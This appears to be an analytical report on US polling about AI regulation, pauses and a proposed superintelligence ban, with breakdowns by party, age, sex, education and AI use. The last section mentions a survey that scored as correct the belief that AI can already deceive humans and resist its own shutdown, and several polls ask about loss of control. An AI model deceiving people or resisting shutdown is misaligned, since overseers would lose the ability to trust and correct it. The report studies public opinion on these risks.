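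A slowdown is also more popular than a stop when people can choose between them. The Quinnipiac University Poll gave adults four options for what AI companies should do. Thirty percent said companies should stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% said companies should slow down. The remaining 23% chose one of the other two options or gave no opinion. CBS News also reported from its September poll that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it.

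The 47% who preferred a slowdown could explain why support for a pause varies so much. Some of them might still say yes if a pollster asked only whether they support a pause. If Quinnipiac had asked only that, support could have been anywhere from about 30%, if only those who chose a stop said yes, to 77%, if everyone who preferred a slowdown did too.

In a 2025 survey for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that works to steer powerful technologies away from extreme risks, 64% supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe, and 73% supported slow, heavily regulated development (*The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI*, 2025). Respondents rated the two approaches separately, and at least 37% supported both (64 + 73 − 100). One approach could follow the other, but respondents weren't asked which they would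 choose if they could have only one.

Support for a pause was 30% in Quinnipiac's survey and 21% in the AI Policy Institute's when the question also offered a milder way to restrain AI. It was 64% in the Future of Life Institute's survey and 63% in the AI Policy Institute's when the question didn't. The surveys had different populations and dates, and the pauses they described weren't identical. But the AI Policy Institute found a similarly large difference among the same voters on the same two days. Most people seem willing to accept a pause if they think the alternative is doing nothing, but considerably fewer want one if companies could continue under strict rules.

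### Bans on superintelligence

A ban on superintelligence, unlike the bans and pauses above, would allow ordinary AI development to continue. Some people who don't want to halt AI might therefore accept a permanent limit on how capable it can become.

The Future of Life Institute's survey, reported in Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), covers these choices in the most detail. Bryson Gillette interviewed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, recruiting them by text message and from panels. Respondents first read a description of "superhuman AI", meaning systems that greatly exceed the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks, such as inventing technologies, outmanoeuvring human organisations and designing better AI. They also read that many researchers thought such systems could follow within months or even weeks of AI that matched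 human experts, and that supporters expected enormous benefits while critics warned of extreme risks.

When respondents then rated specific benefits and risks, 67% thought that solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66% thought that systems becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to. Most (64%) said that developers should either never build superhuman AI or wait until they had shown that it was safe and controllable. About half of that group, or 30% of all adults, said "never".

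Fifty-nine percent of the same adults thought that competing with other countries was a good reason to build superhuman AI, so at least 23% (59 + 64 − 100) saw the competitive benefit but still wanted developers to wait for proof or stop altogether. The survey wasn't entirely neutral. It included the claim that superhuman AI could arrive within weeks, which made the situation sound urgent, and left out that other researchers doubt this. But it gave respondents much more of the case for building than a typical poll does.

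The Future of Life Institute's summary slightly overstates opposition to current practice. It reports that only 5% supported the "status quo of fast, unregulated development", but this is the share who wanted companies to build advanced AI as quickly as possible. Another 11% or so thought companies should develop superhuman AI through normal business processes, which arguably describes the status quo better. About 16% in total supported one of these two approaches, and another 16% held views that Bryson Gillette classed as ambiguous.

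A year later, 58% of registered voters in a Bryson Gillette poll opposed companies building superintelligent AI, Mousicos reports. The question as she describes it had no option to wait for proof of safety, so some of the 58% may want a permanent ban and others only a delay. The result falls between the 30% who said "never" in 2025 and the 64% who said either "never" or "not until it is safe", roughly as one would expect from a question that combines the two positions. The 58% could also include people who would rather have a government or an international project build it.

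### The Sanders–Casar proposal

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 (Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*) and unveiled the bill on 23 September. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of other advanced AI until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that companies would need government approval to deploy advanced systems after the pause. He also reported that the bill faced long odds in a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree on much less sweeping measures.

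The bill defines superintelligence more broadly than most polls do. As Sanders and Casar summarize it in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a system qualifies if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, if someone could easily modify it to do so, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A system that only matches people at many tasks could therefore be illegal, whereas Bryson Gillette's respondents were judging AI that is smarter than people at nearly everything. The new agency would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, and people who broke the ban could face up to 20 years in prison.

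Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the proposal. According to Common Dreams, 68% supported it, including majorities in both parties, and 25% opposed it. The firm released the result on 9 September, two weeks before the lawmakers unveiled the bill, so voters were judging an outline. The Common Dreams story doesn't reproduce the question, name a sponsor or mention any opposing arguments, so it's unclear how favourably the question described the proposal.

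Most voters had probably heard little or nothing about the plan, which was only six days old when the results came out. Yet just 7% gave neither answer, compared with at least 12% unsure on every policy choice in the AI Policy Institute's survey, so many people must have formed a view from the description in the question. According to Common Dreams, the proposal combined the temporary pause with the permanent ban, so someone who wanted only one of them had no clear answer. If the question left out the prison sentences and the new federal agency, including them might have lowered support for the bill.

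The 68% support for the Sanders–Casar proposal is good evidence that the general idea isn't unpopular, but weak evidence that voters prefer it to other measures. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, the share of people choosing a temporary ban was two-thirds lower when the alternative was mandatory standards than when it was no regulation. If support for the proposal fell in the same proportion, it would drop to about 23%. The actual drop might be smaller, because the bill would eventually introduce its own safety rules and its permanent ban would apply only to superintelligence.

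A better poll would describe the whole bill, including its penalties, and give voters the strongest arguments on each side. It would then ask them to choose between the bill, mandatory standards without a pause, and the voluntary commitments companies have already made. The most useful opposing arguments would probably be that China could build superintelligence first and that a new federal agency would gain too much power over a whole industry. Voters who still chose the bill after hearing both would show a much firmer preference than voters who were only asked to accept or reject it.

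## Differences between Democrats, Republicans and independents

In June 2026, 87% of Democrats, 82% of Republicans and 82% of independents agreed with the AI Policy Institute's statement that losing control of AI is a serious risk and that Congress should ensure it is addressed. Partisan differences were much larger on several other questions in the survey and in other polls, although the institute's report calls the survey's partisan differences "negligible".

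### How much a five-point gap can show

The partisan gap on the statement about Congress is five points (87 − 82). A gap has a wider margin of error than either of the two figures, because chance affects both. If shares p₁ and p₂ of two groups of n₁ and n₂ people agree, and d is the design effect, the margin is

1.96 × √(d × [p₁(1−p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1−p₂)/n₂]).

The AI Policy Institute's crosstabs list 361 Democrats and 339 Republicans for this question. If the whole survey's design effect of 1.85 also applies to each party, the margin of error for the gap between them is about ±7 points. The true gap could be anywhere from a 12-point Democratic lead to a 2-point Republican lead. The result is compatible with no difference between the parties but doesn't prove that there is none.

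The difference is clearer when the same people are divided by their 2024 vote. 89% of Harris voters agreed, compared with 80% of Trump voters, and that nine-point gap is slightly larger than its margin of error of ±7 points. Most of the gap comes from Trump voters being unsure more often (13% to 6%), since similar shares of Trump voters (7%) and Harris voters (6%) disagreed with the statement.

Figures for independents need careful reading because pollsters define the group differently. Of the institute's 305 independents, 29% lean towards Democrats and 33% towards Republicans. The Annenberg Public Policy Center seems to count such people as Democrats or Republicans, which leaves only 157 independents in its summer survey and a margin of error of about ±10 points on their answers about regulation.

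### Where the parties differ more

Three more polls help show where the gap widens. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a May Fox News poll that asked registered voters to choose between protecting the public interest and promoting innovation. *Trump and AI* (2026) gives one page of results from a mid-September poll of 1,007 likely voters, without identifying the pollster. *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (Axios, 2026) describes a national poll by Vanderbilt University. In the table, a minus sign means the Republican figure is higher.

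| Question | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is developing too fast (Labow, AP-NORC) | 76% | – | 54% | 22 |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI (Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer) | 80% | 61% | 58% | 22 |
| Support stricter government regulation (商傳媒, Reuters/Ipsos) | 80% | – | 61% | 19 |
| Prefer a temporary ban to no regulation (AI Policy Institute) | 73% | 60% | 56% | 17 |
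| Support an AI pause and a superintelligence ban (Common Dreams, Data for Progress) | 72% | 70% | 63% | 9 |
| Put safety ahead of innovation (*Trump and AI*) | 80% | 77% | 73% | 7 |
| Put the public interest ahead of innovation (Balara, Fox News) | 83% | 82% | 77% | 6 |
| Losing control is a serious risk that Congress should address (AI Policy Institute) | 87% | 82% | 82% | 5 |
| Require safety tests before release (AI Policy Institute) | 72% | 69% | 72% | 0 |
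| Favour regulating AI (Axios, Vanderbilt) | 56% | – | 61% | −5 |
| Support export controls on AI (AI Policy Institute) | 61% | 59% | 72% | −11 |
| Approve of Trump's handling of AI (*Trump and AI*) | 4% | 15% | 40% | −36 |

The largest gaps are too big to be due to chance. Even if only a quarter of AP-NORC's 2,140 respondents belonged to each party, the margin of error on its 22-point gap would be about ±8 points. Annenberg's 22-point gap has a margin of about ±7 points. The nine-point gap on the pause and ban is less certain, because its margin would also be about ±8 points if the Data for Progress sample resembled the AI Policy Institute's.

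The widest partisan gap in the institute's crosstabs is 17 points, on a temporary ban. The institute's report gives the 11-point gap on export controls as "the widest partisan gap in the study", but five gaps in the crosstabs are wider. One of the five appears elsewhere in the report, which notes that 63% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans would bar a local data centre if the alternative came with no AI rules. Among Republicans, 61% preferred government-led standards and 62% preferred required review. Those are solid majorities, but they are below the figure in a chart heading, which states that every oversight measure tested "clears 65%" among Republicans.

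### Goals, pace and the role of government

The parties are closest on broad goals. An off switch was wanted by 88% of Democrats, 86% of independents and 83% of Republicans. Similarly, 84% of Democrats, 79% of independents and 83% of Republicans supported waiting to build smarter-than-human AI until companies can control it. Labow reports that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans rated human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation as highly important aims for government. But Democrats cared more about environmental harm, and Republicans more about economic growth and competition with countries like China, according to Ortutay and Sanders.

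Republicans and Democrats are also about equally concerned about AI in general. Pew Research Center's *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that in a June 2025 survey, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021. The parties' views on regulation differ, according to the headline of Pew's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*.

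The parties differ much more on the pace of AI development. The share who think AI is developing too fast is 22 points higher among Democrats than among Republicans, though 54% of Republicans think so too. The gap on a ban depends on the alternative offered. In the institute's survey, it fell from 17 points to 8 when the alternative was mandatory standards instead of no regulation. Support for the ban also fell, to 26% of Democrats, 19% of independents and 18% of Republicans.

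Polls differ on which party is more supportive of regulating AI. In Annenberg's spring survey, 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought government had done too little to regulate AI. In a Vanderbilt poll published at about the same time, support for regulating AI was five percentage points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. The most likely reason for the difference is that Annenberg asked people to judge what the government had done so far. Republicans controlled the White House and Congress, so Republican respondents who answered "too little" were criticising their own party.

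The rest of Annenberg's answers fit that reading, because the parties disagreed mainly about whether the existing rules were enough. In the summer, 31% of Republicans said government had done about the right amount, compared with 12% of Democrats. Few in either party (9% of Republicans and 8% of Democrats) thought it had done too much. Answering the October Reuters/Ipsos question on "stricter" regulation also involves judging current policy, which may be why the partisan gap on it was nearly as large.

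In an April 2025 University of Massachusetts Amherst poll, 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans supported strict regulation of AI, and 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans thought AI would threaten the future of humanity. These results can be read as agreement or disagreement. In *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues describe the parties as "of one mind" on regulation, partly because party had no significant effect once they controlled for ideology, race, education, gender, income and age. But ideology and party overlap heavily, so controlling for ideology removes much of the difference between Democrats and Republicans, and the 12-point gap in support for regulation still matters to a legislator counting voters.

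Neither party seems to have a settled position on whether the federal government or the states should lead on AI, and polls differ on which party's voters favor federal leadership more. Annenberg found that 57% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 47% of Republicans wanted the federal government to take the lead, with 15% to 17% of each group choosing the states. POLITICO's *Job losses, China threats split GOP on Trump's AI agenda* (2026) reports the opposite pattern, with 59% of Trump voters and 51% of Harris voters choosing the federal government.

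### Security and foreign rivals

Republicans were more likely than Democrats to support several of the security measures in the institute's survey, including export controls. Government testing of AI models for national security risks had the support of 65% of Republicans and 56% of both Democrats and independents. For cybersecurity requirements for AI companies, the figures were 71% of Republicans, 65% of Democrats and 74% of independents. Only the gap on export controls exceeds its margin of error (about ±9 points), and a survey with more than 20 policy questions will probably produce one such gap by chance. Democrats were slightly more likely than Republicans (77% to 74%) to rank keeping AI from America's enemies above developers' freedom to innovate.

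International cooperation could divide the parties more than domestic rules. Balara reports that about six in ten Democrats in Fox's survey wanted the United States to coordinate with other countries on AI, while six in ten Republicans wanted it to act independently and independents split evenly. In the institute's survey, 55% of Democrats, 60% of independents and 49% of Republicans supported shared international safety standards, a gap of only six points between the parties. The institute had compared such standards to agreements on nuclear technology and aviation safety, whereas Fox's choice between coordinating and acting alone was closer to the parties' long-running argument about foreign policy.

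### When President Trump is part of the question

*Trump and AI* is the best test of the president's influence on these gaps because the same people answered questions about AI safety and about Trump's handling of AI. Democrats and Republicans were 7 points apart on putting safety ahead of innovation, 36 points apart on approving of Trump's handling of AI, and 68 points apart on disapproving of it (86% of Democrats, 50% of independents and 18% of Republicans).

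In the same poll, 77% of Republicans approved of Trump's overall performance, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI and 42% had no opinion on it. When asked about his priorities, 42% thought he prioritised innovation, 28% thought safety and 30% weren't sure. Since 73% of Republicans prioritised safety themselves, at least 15% (73 + 42 − 100) did so while believing that Trump prioritised innovation.

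Trump voters who identify with his MAGA movement are less likely than his other voters to put AI safety ahead of beating China. POLITICO asked people to choose between making AI safe and well regulated, even if China develops it faster, and beating China, even with fewer safeguards. MAGA voters split evenly, 42% to 42%, while 54% of Trump's other voters chose safety. MAGA voters may have adopted Trump's view, or people who already held that view may have been more drawn to him. Of all Trump voters, only 13% said the federal government should stay out of regulating AI, and about three-quarters wanted either strict regulations or broad principles.

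Even a passing mention of the administration may change the gap between Democrats and Republicans. When the AI Policy Institute told voters that White House officials were considering a formal safety review of advanced models, 64% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans supported it. A later question compared a similar review to the approval of new drugs, attributed the idea to unnamed officials and offered light-touch oversight as the alternative. In response, 76% of Democrats and 64% of Republicans chose the review. The gap shifted by 14 points, from 2 points higher support among Republicans to 12 points higher among Democrats, almost entirely because Democrats became more favourable.

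That change is slightly larger than chance would usually produce. Its margin of error would be about ±13 points if people's two answers were unrelated, and smaller if they were consistent. Democrats may have disliked the first proposal because it came from Trump's White House. But the comparison with medicines and the different alternative could also have increased their support, and the institute didn't randomly assign the wordings.

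### Red states and blue states

The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found slightly more support among Republicans than Democrats for most of the domestic proposals it asked about, after respondents considered arguments for and against them. It also compared the quarter of respondents in the most Republican states with the quarter in the most Democratic states.

| Proposal, from Program for Public Consultation | Republicans | Democrats | Very red states | Very blue states |
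|---|---|---|---|---|
| Require tests before use | 84% | 81% | 74% | 85% |
| Audit programs already in use | 82% | 78% | 72% | 83% |
| Disclose training data on request | 77% | 76% | 70% | 77% |
| Treaty banning autonomous weapons | 75% | 77% | 71% | 76% |

Independents may partly explain why support was lower in red states but not among Republicans. Overall support for required testing was 79%, below the figure for either party, so people who belonged to neither must have been less supportive. If they were especially sceptical in red states, they could have lowered the figures there. Each group of states had only about 300 respondents, but an 11-point difference is larger than its sampling error of about ±7 points.

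Research by the Institute for Family Studies, which has campaigned against preemption, suggests that red-state voters are open to regulation. *How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) surveyed almost 6,200 people, including large samples in five red states and Michigan. Nationally, 69% wanted major penalties for a company whose AI system "went rogue" and shut down a power plant, and support tended to be higher in the red states. Penalties after an accident are different from government approval beforehand, which may partly explain the contrast with the Maryland results.

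In another experiment, Toscano and Stone told each respondent about a Democratic or Republican candidate who held one of three randomly assigned positions: making AI companies liable for harm to children, limiting state AI laws, or speeding up permits for data centre power. Respondents said whether the position made them more or less likely to vote for the candidate. Both Trump and Harris voters said they were more likely to vote for candidates who supported liability. Republican candidates who supported limiting state AI laws lost support among voters of both parties in red states, but not in purple or blue ones.

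Random assignment makes this better evidence than an ordinary opinion question, although Toscano and Stone acknowledge that people are poor judges of what would change their votes. They decided to compare all red, purple and blue states only after noticing that Republicans in their chosen states differed from those elsewhere, which makes a chance finding more likely. The Institute for Family Studies' *Trump Voters in Red States Oppose AI Accelerationism* calls fast, lightly regulated AI "a political loser for Republicans", but in the experiment Republican voters nationally were fairly neutral about preemption and new power plants. None of the three positions concerned loss of control.

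### Why the gap on losing control is small

One possible explanation is that Democrats and Republicans really do agree. People can want humans to stay in charge of machines whatever their views on taxes, immigration or the size of government. The Maryland results support this explanation, because partisan differences stayed small after people had heard the arguments against regulation. The institute's results support it too. Given a choice between no regulation and mandatory standards that cover human control, 82% of Democrats, 74% of independents and 77% of Republicans chose the standards. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was also five points on this question, even though it described a policy and offered an alternative.

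The wording of the statement about Congress may also hide disagreement between the parties. Some people agree with survey statements regardless of content, but this could hide only a little disagreement. If 18% of each party had agreed without reading the statement, the 5-point gap between Democrats and Republicans would be about 6 points among everyone else. High agreement also leaves less room for a gap, but that doesn't fully explain why the parties differ less on this statement than on whether AI is developing too fast. Republicans were 1.4 times as likely as Democrats not to agree with the statement (18% compared with 13%) and 1.9 times as likely not to say that AI is developing too fast (46% compared with 24%).

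The statement's vagueness about what Congress should do is a more serious problem, because Democrats and Republicans may have had different measures in mind. Some of the institute's results suggest they did, since 70% of Democrats and 62% of Republicans preferred required review to voluntary review, and the gap on a temporary ban was wider. The parties probably disagree somewhat about how far Congress should go, but majorities of both chose the stricter option on both questions.

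The third explanation is that voters have not yet received clear party cues, meaning signals from leaders about which side their party is on. The signals on AI are mixed. Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a right-wing ally of Trump, have both called for federal action, 商傳媒 reports, while Trump has argued against slowing down. Other Republicans, including Florida's governor, Ron DeSantis, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, have broken with Trump over state laws, according to POLITICO. Trump has also backed voluntary safety commitments, so a Republican voter can support keeping AI under control without opposing him.

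This explanation fits the gaps between the parties quite well. They are far apart on the pace of AI development, where Trump has taken a clear position, and close together on keeping human control of AI, which he hasn't argued against. But Republicans might be less worried about pace even without Trump, perhaps because they put more weight on economic growth. All three explanations can also be partly true.

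### What happens when leaders take sides

*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, studies why state lawmakers initially cooperated on AI. They surveyed 129 legislative offices in 44 states in late 2021 and early 2022, and examined the debates behind laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. The parties had no established positions on AI at the time, and lawmakers from both listened to academic experts. Cooperation became harder as AI became tied to issues the parties already disagreed on, lobbyists became better organised, and proposals moved from gathering information to stricter rules. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted took part. Politicians may also divide sooner than voters do.

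Annenberg's results show a similar link between the public's views on AI and older party disputes. In the summer survey, 58% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans expected AI to harm environmental protection, which has long divided the parties. That 21-point gap compares with 9 points on privacy, which divides them less, where 74% of Democrats and 65% of Republicans expected harm. Independents fell between the parties on both, at 50% for environmental protection and 68% for privacy. If loss of control comes to seem like an environmental or labour issue, the parties may disagree more about it too.

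There are signs that opinion on AI is becoming more partisan. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Democrats and Republicans had roughly the same opinion of AI companies in the 2024 Axios Harris Poll 100, a ranking of corporate reputations, but that by 2026 Democrats had become much more negative and Republicans more positive. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* reports that voters' views on AI and jobs already follow party lines. Campaigns are also looking for ways to use the issue. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, criticises a Blue Rose Research survey whose last slide identifies which messages about AI increase "support for Democrats".

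Experiments on party cues suggest that leaders can widen partisan gaps, though perhaps not quickly. In a study summarised by PoliSciData, 12,177 Americans read real news articles about political proposals, with or without the party cues. The cues had mostly modest effects on opinion, smaller than in many earlier experiments with artificial cues. According to NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026), people rely less on their party when they get clear information about a policy, but encouraging them to think harder made no measurable difference.

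Small effects can add up when political leaders repeat a message for years. *Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes* attributes the party divide on vaccines mainly to the cumulative effect of leaders' statements. In its experiments, corrective information made vaccines seem less harmful only when it came from someone in the respondent's own party. If opinion on AI followed the same pattern, warnings about losing control might persuade only supporters of the party that gave them.

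*Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026) describes an experiment that used party cues about AI itself. Researchers warned some participants that a chatbot was biased against their party, and illustrated the warning with a photo of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, beside either Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi. The warning made the chatbot less persuasive on economic policy. Partisan suspicion can therefore affect how people respond to an AI system, but the experiment didn't measure whether a party leader can change people's minds about controlling AI.

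A pollster could test whether the parties' agreement is firm by describing the same control bill to everyone and telling a random half that Trump opposes it. If it is, the gap between the parties should be about the same in both halves. Measuring a change in the gap to within 10 points would take roughly 600 people from each party in each half, assuming about 70% support and a design effect of 1.85. That is about 2,400 Democrats and Republicans, more than three times as many as the AI Policy Institute interviewed in June.

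## Differences by age, sex, education and use of AI

In the AI Policy Institute's June survey, voters of different ages disagreed more than voters of different parties. The share who were more concerned than excited about AI was 41% among voters aged 18 to 34 and 73% among those 65 and over. Three age gaps in the crosstabs are wider than this one, although the institute describes it as the widest demographic split in its study. Two of the three are 37 points, one on a bill to require safety tests before release and the other on authorising the Center for AI Standards and Innovation by law.

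| Share of each age group | 18–34 (215 people) | 35–49 (282) | 50–64 (204) | 65+ (306) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI | 41% | 50% | 53% | 73% |
| Losing control is a serious risk that Congress should address | 77% | 85% | 80% | 89% |
| Prefer mandatory standards to no regulation | 75% | 71% | 79% | 84% |
| Prefer required to voluntary review | 50% | 62% | 67% | 74% |
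| Support the bill on safety tests | 46% | 72% | 76% | 83% |

If the survey's overall design effect applies to each age group, the margin of error is about ±11 points for the 32-point gap in concern between the youngest and oldest, and about ±9 points for the 12-point gap on the statement about Congress.

### Worry and support for action

At least 36% of the youngest voters (77 − 41) agreed with the statement about Congress without being more concerned than excited about AI. To answer the question about excitement, voters had to weigh all their hopes for AI against all their fears, whereas the statement was about one danger. A student who enjoys chatbots and looks forward to new medicines can still want Congress to make sure that nobody loses control of AI.

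The statement also gave no opposing argument, which may have mattered more for young voters. The testing bill was presented with an argument on each side, and support for it was 31 points lower than agreement with the statement among the youngest voters, but only 6 points lower among those aged 65 and over. Of the youngest voters, 50% preferred compulsory review to voluntary review, compared with 65% of all voters.

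Trust in companies may be part of the reason, since 35% of the youngest voters wanted AI companies to lead on safety standards, compared with 15% of the oldest. Random clicking can explain only a little. A third of people choosing at random among three answers would disagree with the statement about Congress, but only 9% of the youngest group disagreed, so at most about 27% were answering at random. Removing that many would raise the group's support for the bill only from 46% to about 51%.

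### Whether younger people really worry less

Polls with better samples contradict the institute's finding that young adults worry least. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's summer survey, 47% of adults under 30 (213 people) expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, compared with 30% of those 65 and over (289 people). The margin of error on that 17-point gap is about ±11 points. When Pew asked about concern and excitement less than two weeks after the institute did, 55% of adults under 30 were more concerned than excited, similar to the 51% at ages 30 to 49, according to Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026).

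The polls' different middle answers don't seem to explain why their results disagree. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) notes that many people choose a middle answer when a survey offers one. But about a third of young people chose one in each poll, saying they were equally concerned and excited in Pew's and neutral or not sure in the institute's.

The institute's focus on likely voters doesn't explain it well either. Fox News drew its December 2025 sample from a voter file, and Balara reports that voters under 30 were more likely than those 65 and over to favour a slower pace of AI development.

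The most likely cause is the institute's use of opt-in panels. These panels were especially inaccurate for adults under 30 in Pew's comparison of survey methods, and they may attract young people who are comfortable with technology. Bryson Gillette's 2025 survey, which recruited partly from panels, also found that younger adults were less cautious. Its published profiles imply that about 22% of adults aged 18 to 34 and 14% of older adults wanted companies to develop superhuman AI through normal business processes or as fast as possible.

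Young people's support for action is better established than their lack of worry. In Annenberg's survey, 74% of adults under 30 and 70% of those 65 and over said government had done too little to regulate AI, a difference well within sampling error. The oldest group, rather than the youngest, combined relatively low worry with strong support in this survey. Since 30% of them expected AI to have a negative impact on the country, at least 40% said government had done too little without expecting a negative impact.

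Work may be one reason older people are less pessimistic. In a June 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 63% of adults aged 65 and over expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 72% to 74% in each younger age group.

### Men and women

Women are more worried about AI than men, but they are not consistently more supportive of regulation. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 65% of the 533 women and 47% of the 474 men were more concerned than excited. The strongest answer, "mostly concerned", was chosen by 44% of women and 23% of men. But 83% of women and 84% of men agreed with the statement about Congress.

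Women were less supportive of some specific measures. For example, 55% of women and 64% of men backed government safety testing of AI models. This gap was largely because more women were unsure. Among people who gave an opinion, 71% of women and 74% of men backed testing. Uncertainty explains less of the gap on shared international safety standards, which 48% of women and 62% of men supported. Among people who gave an opinion, the figures were 63% and 72%. Women were more supportive than men of a temporary ban when the alternative was no regulation (68% to 58%).

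Pew Research Center's *Women are more negative about the future of AI than men* (2026) suggests that the sexes differ more in whether they expect AI to benefit them than in whether they expect it to harm them. In February, 17% of women and 29% of men expected AI to affect them personally for the better, while 33% of women and 27% of men expected it to affect them for the worse. Unfamiliarity with chatbots does not obviously explain these differences, since 44% of each sex in the same survey had used ChatGPT, although men were more likely to use several of its rivals.

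When Fox News asked who should oversee AI, men and voters aged 65 and over leaned towards Congress, while women and younger voters leaned towards the tech industry. Balara gives no figures for these groups, and the differences may be small because voters as a whole were so divided. The institute's survey found a similar pattern by age but not by sex, with 19% of women preferring company-led standards, compared with 30% of men. The two surveys may differ on sex because Fox split the pro-government answers among three options, which could have left industry in first place among women.

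### Education, income, race and place

Graduates and non-graduates are about equally worried, but they differ on remedies. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 57% of the 320 voters with a bachelor's degree and 55% of the 687 without one were more concerned than excited. Given a choice between a temporary ban and mandatory standards, 25% of non-graduates chose the ban, compared with 13% of graduates. The testing bill had the support of 80% of graduates and 66% of non-graduates. Graduates may have more confidence in regulators, while people with less confidence may trust a simple ban more.

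The institute and Annenberg published no results by income or religion. Bryson Gillette found similar patterns by income and education. An immediate pause was among the three most popular approaches for adults with household incomes under $50,000, but not for those with higher incomes.

The largest racial difference in the institute's survey was in general concern. Among white voters (702 people), 62% were more concerned than excited, compared with 36% of Black voters (185 people). Black voters were evenly split between government-led and company-led standards (41% to 40%), while white voters preferred government-led standards by 67% to 20%. The gap on the statement about Congress (85% to 79%) is within its margin of error of about ±9 points. The survey included only 55 Hispanic voters, so a result near 50% for them would have a margin of error of about ±18 points, which is too wide to be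 useful.

Part of the racial gap in concern reflects age. Black voters made up 17% of the youngest group in the institute's weighted sample and 5% of the oldest. The institute doesn't publish the weighted size of each age group, but shares of roughly 19%, 25%, 26% and 30%, from youngest to oldest, reproduce its overall results. With those shares, if concern varied only by age, 51% of Black voters and 58% of white voters would have been more concerned than excited. Age therefore accounts for about 7 points of the 26-point gap.

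Place seems to matter less, at least in areas with close elections. AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) reports a February survey of 3,969 likely voters in eight states with competitive Senate races: Alaska, Georgia, Iowa, Maine, Michigan, Minnesota, North Carolina and Ohio. Eighty-one percent preferred mandatory standards to no regulation, as did 81% of 2,830 likely voters in ten toss-up House districts in January. The national figure in June was 78%, which is within sampling error of 81%. The announcement gives no results for individual states, so opinion could differ between them. It also doesn't cover opinion in places with safe seats.

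Rural adults may be less likely to trust anyone for guidance on AI safety. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 29% of them trusted nobody, compared with about one in five adults overall.

### Whether using AI reduces worry

Annenberg divided its summer sample by how often people had used AI in the past month. Light users had used it once to a few times, and heavy users had used it many times or almost every day.

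| Annenberg Public Policy Center, summer 2026 | Non-users (253 people) | Light users (583) | Heavy users (483) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expect a negative impact on the country | 54% | 40% | 29% |
| Expect a positive impact on the country | 9% | 14% | 29% |
| Expect a negative impact on jobs | 58% | 59% | 57% |
| Expect a negative impact on privacy | 68% | 69% | 69% |
| Government has done too little to regulate AI | 71% | 70% | 63% |

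Heavy users of AI were much less pessimistic overall than people who never used it, but just as worried about jobs and privacy. They differed in seeing more benefits. For example, 44% expected AI to improve education, compared with 14% of non-users. The 8-point difference between the groups on regulation is within its margin of error of about ±9 points. If everyone used AI, the public might therefore be more hopeful about it without being much less willing to regulate it.

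The table can't show whether using AI reduces worry or whether less worried people use it more. Someone who finds a chatbot helpful may come to fear AI less, and someone who thinks AI is dangerous may refuse to try it. A third factor, such as a job that requires AI, could also affect both use and worry.

Age complicates the first explanation, that using AI reduces worry. In Annenberg's survey, 37% of adults under 30 were heavy users, compared with 21% of those 65 and over, yet the younger group was more pessimistic. If use does reduce worry, something else about being young must increase it by more. Annenberg interviewed mostly the same people in spring and summer, so it could check whether those who took up AI in between became more optimistic than similar people who didn't. If they did, that would be better evidence that use changes people's views.

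*Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) found a related pattern for AI that could have feelings or other experiences. Members of the public who used generative AI more often were more opposed to banning such systems and less likely to think them dangerous. The analysis controlled for age, gender, religiosity and politics, so those traits probably don't explain the link, but it doesn't show whether the AI use or the views came first.

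### Knowledge of AI

Opinions seem to vary with how much people know about AI and whether they use it. In its survey for the Future of Life Institute, Bryson Gillette tested 2,000 adults on what AI could already do and grouped them by score. About 480 people (24%) scored high, 1,220 (61%) moderate and 300 (15%) low.

Among high scorers, 77% thought that systems becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 66% of moderate scorers and 52% of low scorers. People who described themselves as advanced or expert in AI had views closer to those of the low scorers. Unrestricted development was supported by 46% of these self-described experts, 39% of daily users and 39% of low scorers.

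People who scored higher on the test of AI understanding were more likely to fear losing control of AI, but the test partly measured that fear. It counted as correct the answers that AI could already deceive humans and act to prevent its own shutdown, so people who believed in these dangers got higher scores. High scorers were also older, better educated and more likely to be white than low scorers.

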